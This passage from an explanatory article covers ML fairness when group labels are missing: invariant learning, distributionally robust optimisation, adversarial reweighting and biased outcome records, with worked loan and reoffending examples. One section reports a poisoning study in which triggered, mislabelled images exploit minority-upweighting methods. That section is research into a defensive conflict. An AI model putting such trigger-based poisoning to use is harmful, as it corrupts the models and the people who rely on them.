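| World 2: the first feature is spurious | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

Within each group, whether one feature matches is independent of whether the other does. In World 1, both match for 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of group 1 and 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5% of group 2, which averages 63.75%. In World 2, the shares are 68% and 59.5%, which have the same average. The other three figures are also the same in both worlds.

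A model that follows the second feature is wrong 15% of the time in both worlds. In World 1, its error rates are 20% and 10%, but in World 2 they are 15% in both groups. As with the census data, the pooled data can't identify the error gap or the right correction, so a training method that uses only pooled data has no basis for treating the two worlds differently. If the model were later applied to a group in which the spurious feature matched only 10% of the time, it would classify 10% of that group correctly in World 1 and 85% in World 2.

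Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalizes this example. For any such mixture of groups in which the spurious features are related to the answer, another process with a different set of invariant features can produce the same data.

One experiment tested the consequences on two sets of coloured digits. In the first set, the digit's shape was the invariant feature and its colour was spurious. The second set reversed these roles. In the test data, the spurious feature matched the answer only 10% of the time. The methods tested included EIIL, which infers groups from a biased model's predictions, and invariant risk minimisation, which uses known groups to look for features that support the same best classifier in each group.

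| Test accuracy | Group labels | Shape invariant | Colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Every method that did not use group labels did badly on at least one dataset. EIIL did well on the first dataset because an assumption built into the method happened to be correct for that dataset.

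Group labels remove the ambiguity, and so does a correct assumption about which features are spurious. Lin and colleagues propose using an extra recorded variable, such as a date or location, to divide people into groups. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that their method finds the invariant features if the variable meets two conditions:

- Given the invariant features, no grouping based on the variable improves predictions of the answer.
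- For each spurious feature, some grouping based on the variable changes how well that feature predicts the answer.

The method can also provably fail if either condition does not hold. The bank could try using the year of each loan, but the year would violate the first condition if a recession made borrowers with the same invariant features more likely to default. The bank can't construct a suitable variable by giving each borrower a separate weight based on features and outcome, because such a variable can reveal the outcome.

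In one test, classifiers learned to detect smiles in CelebA photographs from training data in which the researchers had made smiling misleadingly related to gender. Ordinary training had a worst-case accuracy of 47.6%. Using one other annotation, such as whether the person looked young, gave the same result, while using seven raised it to 67.3%. Invariant risk minimisation with gender labels reached 75.0%.

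Inferred groups can also miss part of a problem. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) analysed data with two spurious features of different strength. EIIL splits the data by the stronger one. The weaker one then predicts the answer equally well in both inferred groups, so the final model still uses it.

### Protecting the worst-off subset

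If a client does not know the groups but can assume that none is smaller than a certain size, it can try to protect every subset of at least that size. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea for services that people can stop using. If a speech recogniser works badly for a minority, members of that minority may stop using it. The next model is then trained on less data from them and may work even worse for those who remain.

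Their method, distributionally robust optimisation, gives people different weights and minimises the average loss under the worst weighting. Let ℓ be a person's loss and w the person's weight, with an average weight of 1. The objective is

minimise over models: max over w of E[w · ℓ], subject to E[(w − 1)²] ≤ r.

If the smallest group makes up at least a share α of the population, setting r = (1/α − 1)² ensures that the worst-case loss is at least as high as every group's average loss. Reducing the worst-case loss therefore lowers an upper bound on every group's average loss. For α = 0.2, r is 16.

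An equivalent form, the dual, replaces the search over weightings with a search for a single cut-off η:

min over η of C · √E[max(ℓ − η, 0)²] + η.

People with losses below η have no influence, and those above it count for more as their losses grow. The paper gives C as √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1). By the definition above, √(r + 1) would be enough, so the paper's larger value gives a valid but looser ceiling. The developer can treat η as a setting and train the model to minimise E[max(ℓ − η, 0)²].

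Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on an autocomplete system trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets using different versions of the system and rate it, then used the ratings to simulate how the user population would change. For the African-American English tweets, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of people willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction with the other tweets fell slightly. Because the researchers assigned the tweets, the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing.

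Lahoti and colleagues restrict the weights. A second model, the adversary, assigns each training example a weight based on its features and correct answer. The two models train in turn on

min over θ, max over φ: Σ λ_φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) · ℓ(h_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where h_θ is the classifier and λ_φ is the adversary's weight. With f_φ as the adversary's output between 0 and 1, the weight on example i is

λ_φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) = 1 + n · f_φ(xᵢ, yᵢ)/Σⱼ f_φ(xⱼ, yⱼ),

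so every example keeps some influence. A linear adversary worked best on their small datasets. It can emphasise a region such as "young people who repaid", but not an arbitrary list of individuals.

The performance measure is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person whose answer is 1 above a random person whose answer is 0. The settings shown here were chosen by overall AUC, without group labels. The last column shows results when group labels are used to give more weight to rare combinations of group and answer.

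| AUC in the worst-served group | Ordinary training | Hashimoto and colleagues | Lahoti and colleagues | Weighting with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 | 0.877 |
| Law school | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 0.784 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 | 0.678 |

The adversary improved the worst-served group's results slightly on two datasets and made them worse on COMPAS. For the smallest group in Adult, the improvement was larger, from 0.875 to 0.942.

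Neither method can solve the college's problem. The adversary can find group B during training, because its members are the students whose answer is 0, but the classifier has to score new students from their features alone. At a score of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 for members of A and 1.61 for members of B. The worst group's loss is lowest at a score of 0.5, which is again equivalent to a coin toss. Both groups then have a loss of 0.69, and the average loss rises from 0.50 to 0.69.

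Something similar happened on real data in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to predict yes-or-no answers using squared error. With Hashimoto and colleagues' method, the error was close to 0.25 in every group on the law school and COMPAS data, which is what a constant score of 0.5 gives. This happened even though the method was given the true size of the smallest group. Ordinary training had an average error of 0.129 on the law school data.

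Wang and colleagues' method reduces the spread of losses across individuals while trying not to raise the average loss. On the law school data, it lowered the worst group's squared error from 0.198 to 0.191, with almost no change in the average. It usually did little to improve accuracy, because a decision changes only when a score crosses the threshold. They conclude that regression models can be made fairer without group information or a loss of performance, but that classifiers usually cannot.

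*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) instead lets an algorithm define the groups. One network sorts people into groups by their features, and each group has its own classifier. Training aims to make each classifier at least as accurate for its group as a single classifier for everyone or any other group's classifier would be.

| Overall accuracy | One classifier for everyone | Separate classifiers by sensitive attribute | Two learned groups |
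|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (race) | 81.3% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| German credit (sex) | 70.7% | 65.9% | 74.2% |
| Bank marketing (age) | 88.9% | 88.8% | 90.2% |

Small differences deserve caution because the paper reports both 81.9% and 83.2% for what appears to be the same setting on a violent reoffending dataset. The promise of "no harm" applies only to the learned groups, not to race or sex. In the college example, all 100 students would fall into one learned group with an error rate of 20%, and both conditions could hold even if the model was wrong about every member of group B. Cai and colleagues' guarantee that learned groups can do as well as real ones holds only if the features can reproduce the real groups.

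All these methods involve training the model, so a client can't apply them directly to a vendor's closed classifier. The bank could train a replacement on its 4,000 borrowers but would lose whatever the vendor's model had learned from other data.

### Minorities and noise

Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, because the worst-off subset may not match any group known to suffer discrimination. The difficulty is especially clear when the errors are wrong decisions instead of graded losses. In the invented example, the bank's model is wrong about 400 of 4,000 people, and the smaller group has 800 members. The worst subset of 800 consists of those 400 people and any 400 others, so its error rate is 50%. A correction that moved 100 mistakes from group B to group A would not change that figure.

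Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved a general version. If every wrong decision counts as 1 and every right one as 0, the worst weighting puts as much weight as possible on the mistakes. The worst-case error then depends only on how many mistakes there are. It ranks models in the same order as their overall error, until it reaches 100% and can't distinguish between them. For Hashimoto and colleagues' constraint, the worst-case error is

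e + √(r · e · (1 − e)),

where e is the overall error, and it reaches 100% once e is 1/(1 + r). With r at 16, that happens at an overall error of just 5.9%. The bank's model, at 10%, is already past that point.

Training usually uses a graded loss, which can change the result. But Hu and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no classification, a solution of the robust problem also solves an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. They propose that the user supply groups and that everyone in a group get the same weight. When they grouped the Adult data by the correct answer, the worst-case error fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the overall error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. This grouping needs no demographic data, but protecting a racial group this way requires knowing who belongs to it.

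Errors in the repayment records make the problem worse. Suppose the bank sets η at 1. A member of group B who repaid despite a score of 0.3 has a loss of 1.2. A borrower with a score of 0.9 who repaid, but whom a clerk wrongly recorded as a defaulter, has a loss of 2.3. The method weights people by how far their loss exceeds η, so the clerk's mistake counts more than six times as much as the model's mistake about the member of group B.

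Lahoti and colleagues tested this by randomly reversing some of the correct answers in the Adult training data. Both their method and Hashimoto and colleagues' performed worse for women as the errors increased. The two did about equally well until 20% of the answers were wrong, after which Hashimoto and colleagues' method got sharply worse. The researchers had set its minimum group size to 20%, so beyond that point the protected subset could consist entirely of examples with wrong answers.

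The confusion also helps attackers. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) poisoned image datasets by adding examples designed to make a model learn a mistake. In the attack shown below, 1% of the training images had a small trigger pattern and a wrong class label. The researchers then used Just Train Twice, which uses a first model's mistakes to find minority examples, and GEORGE, which looks for small clusters in a network's internal features.

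| | Smallest real group picked out | Poisoned examples picked out | Attack success | Attack success without extra weight on poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | 94.6% | 98.5% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Just Train Twice, CelebA | 96.7% | 99.9% | 97.7% | 0.3% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | 93.4% | 98.5% | 15.8% | 0.4% |

Both methods identified minority examples, but they identified the poisoned examples even more reliably and gave those extra weight too. A defence that removes unusual examples tends to remove minority examples as well. On a sample of CelebA, one such defence stopped the attack but also discarded many blond men. Worst-group accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers prevented the defence from removing minority examples. Combining the defence with methods that protect minorities did not resolve the conflict between removing poisoned examples and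 keeping minority ones.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that in some conditions poisoned examples nearly always have higher losses than real minority examples, so no cut-off on loss can keep the minority and exclude the poison. The conditions are strict. Suppose the model gives the recorded answer an average probability of 0.6 for the minority and 0.2 for the poison. The theorem then guarantees that the poison has the higher loss in at least 90% of comparisons only if the standard deviation of those probabilities is at most about 0.05 in each set. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem that the problem arises in practice.

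### When the recorded answers are biased

Every correction so far treats the recorded answers as correct. If discrimination has affected them, the correction will reproduce it. Let y be the true answer and y′ the recorded one. The model's true residual is

f − y = (f − y′) + (y′ − y).

An auditor can measure only the first part, f − y′. Even if the correction brings the average of f − y′ to zero in every subgroup, the scores remain biased by the average of y′ − y.

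Random recording errors may do little harm to decisions. If 90% of a group repay and a clerk reverses 20% of the records at random, the records show 74% repaying. A correction would lower the group's average score to 0.74, still well above a cutoff of one half. Errors that depend on group membership are more serious. Reoffending data such as COMPAS record new criminal charges, not every new crime, so differences in policing can look like differences in behaviour. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that noisy and biased answers partly explain their method's poor results on COMPAS, but their experiment tested only random errors.

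Suppose 30% of people in both groups reoffend, but police catch 60% of the reoffenders in group A and 90% in group B. An accurate model gives everyone a score of 0.30.

| | True rate | Recorded rate | Original score | Residual against the records | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 18% | 0.30 | +0.12 | 0.18 |
| Group B | 30% | 27% | 0.30 | +0.03 | 0.27 |

If the features reveal each person's group, the correction turns an accurate model into one that rates group B as one and a half times as risky as group A. The new scores are calibrated in both groups, and the model passes every audit against the records. Using a better auditor makes the disparity between the groups worse. If the features contained no information about group, everyone would receive the same score, which would be too low but would not favour either group.

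Group labels alone would not solve this problem. The client would see recorded reoffending rates of 18% and 27%, but not why they differ. A recorded rate of 27% could mean that 30% reoffended and police caught 90% of them, or that 45% reoffended and police caught 60%. To correct the scores, the client would also need to know how often police catch reoffenders in each group, or have a sample with more reliable data on who reoffended. With the group labels and the detection rates, it could divide 0.18 by 0.6 and 0.27 by 0.9 to recover the true rate of 30% in each group.

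Repayment records are usually more reliable, but the outcomes they record can reflect discrimination. If lenders charged group B higher interest, some of its members may have defaulted because of the extra cost. A model that predicts those defaults accurately would give similar applicants low scores even if the bank now offered them fairer terms. The residuals would not reveal this, because the scores match what happened under the old terms. The bank could look for this effect by comparing the repayment rates of similar borrowers who had paid different interest rates, but it would need group labels to find out whether lenders had charged group B more.
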